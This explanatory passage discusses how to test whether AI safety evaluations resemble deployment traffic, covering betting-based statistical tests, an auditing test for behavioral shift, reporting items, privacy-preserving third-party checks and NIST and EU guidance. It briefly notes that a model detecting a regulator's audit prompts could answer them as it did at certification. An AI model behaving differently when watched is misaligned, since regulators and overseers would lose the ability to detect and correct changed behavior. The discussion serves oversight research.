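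A long period without a difference can delay detection of a later one. If the evaluation matched the traffic's mix of topics for the first 100 pairs, the bets above would typically reduce the wealth to about 0.08, and it would have to recover from there. The developer could reset the wealth to 1 each month and raise the threshold from 20 to 240, which would keep the chance of a false alarm over a year below 5 percent.

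### Auditing shifts in behavior

A test that runs indefinitely will eventually detect even a trivial difference. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, which Leo Richter and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, adds a tolerance ε, so the null hypothesis is that the distance between two distributions is at most ε. The distance is the largest gap between a function's average under one distribution and its average under the other, among all the functions that a small neural network can produce within set limits.

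The test divides each betting factor by e^ε. If the distance is at most ε, the expected factor before division is at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds e^ε, so the wealth still can't grow on average. The division also makes the test less sensitive. In the three-topic example, the gap between the averages of g is 0.3. With a tolerance of 0.05, the test needs about 17 pairs instead of 14. With a tolerance of 0.25, the wealth tends to shrink, so the test will probably never reject even though the gap exceeds the tolerance.

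Richter and colleagues apply the test to a model's outputs instead of its inputs. They consider a regulator that certified a model and can access the deployed version only through an API. The regulator sends each prompt to both versions, scores both responses for a behavior such as toxicity, and bets on the difference.

The researchers evaluated the test with zero tolerance on three small open models. They removed each model's safety training by fine-tuning and saved ten altered versions of each. Given up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80 percent of changes even in the Llama 3 versions closest to the original, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. False positives stayed below 5 percent when the researchers compared each original model with itself.

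They also measured the distance from Llama 3 to seven variants: one that differed only in its sampling settings, five they had trained on unrelated tasks, and one without safety restrictions. A regulator could use a harmless variant like the first to decide how much distance to tolerate.

Unlike a comparison of inputs, this audit can reveal that a model's behavior has changed since certification. But it reveals changes only on the regulator's prompts, and a model that detects those prompts could respond to them as it did at certification. The absence of an alarm also doesn't show that behavior has stayed the same. Showing that would require an equivalence test.

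### What a developer would have to publish

Readers need several facts to judge the claim that an evaluation "matches deployment traffic." The table compares these facts with Kaur's template for reporting evaluations that found no harmful outputs.

| Item | What to publish | Closest entries in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling frame | Product, dates, languages, unit, and the share of traffic each filter removed | Unit of analysis |
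| Representation | Features, embedding model and version, and test | None |
| Margin | Largest difference accepted as negligible, with the reason and date of registration | None |
| Power | Smallest planted difference of each kind that the test reliably detects | Minimum detectable effect and power |
| Dependence | Sizes of user and template clusters, and how the test handled them | Correlation within clusters and effective sample size |
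| Result | Distance, confidence interval, and ordinary variation between weeks | Distance to each component of deployment traffic |
| Attempts | Number of versions and tests, including failures | None |

The template's 22 entries cover the whole argument from test results to a safety claim, and only one concerns how closely the evaluation resembles traffic. That entry usefully includes a separate distance to each component of traffic, such as ordinary use and deliberate attacks, because a single overall distance could hide a large mismatch in a small but dangerous component. But a distance means little without its representation and metric, which the template doesn't include.

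Kaur also asks evaluators to test their attack methods on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Similarly, planting a known difference in traffic shows whether a test that found no difference could have detected one.

Developers already have most of this information when they run the test, but current reports contain far less. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials. None of the documents described the dependence between prompts.

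### Checks without access to traffic

Publishing these details would let outsiders check the reasoning but not the data. Williams and colleagues write that the strongest evidence probably comes from private traffic, which only developers hold. Public chat datasets are an imperfect substitute.

A trusted third party, such as a government institute or an auditing firm, could run the comparison inside the developer's systems. It should draw its own sample from the logs and use at least one representation that the developer doesn't know in advance. It would then publish the distance and confidence interval without releasing any messages.

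Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep test sets under controlled access so that developers can't train on them. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test Data* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a US program of this kind, which will initially cover models that process both images and text. But keeping the test data secret doesn't make it resemble real use, so someone would still have to compare it with deployment traffic.

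If the evaluator wants to hide its prompts and the developer has to protect its users' messages, they could use secure multiparty computation, a set of cryptographic methods that let two parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to each other. The MMD is well suited to this because each party can calculate the average similarity within its own sample, so they need the cryptography only for the average similarity between the samples. The bootstrap equivalence test by Liu and Gandy needs little more, because each party can resample its own inputs and share only the resulting distances.

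For broad topics, the developer could instead publish counts with differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to hide whether any one person's data is included. If it sampled one message from each of 100,000 users, a fairly strong privacy setting might add noise with a standard deviation of about 3 messages per topic. For a topic with a 5 percent share, random sampling alone gives a standard deviation of about 69 messages, so the added noise would hardly matter. But the noise would hide a category with only one or two messages, and some of the most dangerous requests may be that rare.

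None of these methods proves that the developer supplied all its traffic. An auditor could send messages from ordinary accounts and later check that they appear in the logs. If the developer had left out 1 percent of messages at random, an auditor who sent 300 messages would find at least one missing about 95 percent of the time. Selective omissions are harder to detect, because the auditor's messages would have to resemble the ones left out.

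### What official guidance asks for

US guidance on this subject is voluntary, so it doesn't require a statistical comparison. In January 2026, NIST announced a draft, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run them, and report the results. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark Testing* (Smith, 2026), the draft's principles include external validity, meaning relevance to real-world use. The draft also recommends that evaluators report uncertainty and qualify their claims.

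In March, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) wrote in another NIST report that best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed AI systems were still at an early stage.

International guidance has a similar gap. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, covers automated evaluations but excludes the interpretation of results, adversarial testing and evaluations of agents.

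The EU comes closer to a requirement. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign as a way to comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to evaluations with external validity, which means that the results are a suitable proxy for the model's behavior outside the test. They can show this by documenting the test environment, its diversity, and how it differs from the real world. The Code doesn't require a statistical comparison with deployment traffic, and it mentions sample size, statistical significance and power only under internal validity, which concerns accuracy within the test.

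Other parts of the Code would support such a comparison. Signatories must run evaluations with tools and software that match those the model is likely to have in use, and must update their reports if its use changes materially or new developments undermine the external validity of their evaluations. The Code also lists privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs as one way to monitor a model after release. It repeatedly asks for state-of-the-art evaluation methods, so regulators might come to expect comparisons with traffic if leading developers adopted them.

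For now, the Code gives outsiders much better access to evaluations than to traffic. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and many more on request. Independent evaluators get access to the model, to its reasoning where available, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code does not require signatories to give the AI Office or the evaluators a sample of users' requests.
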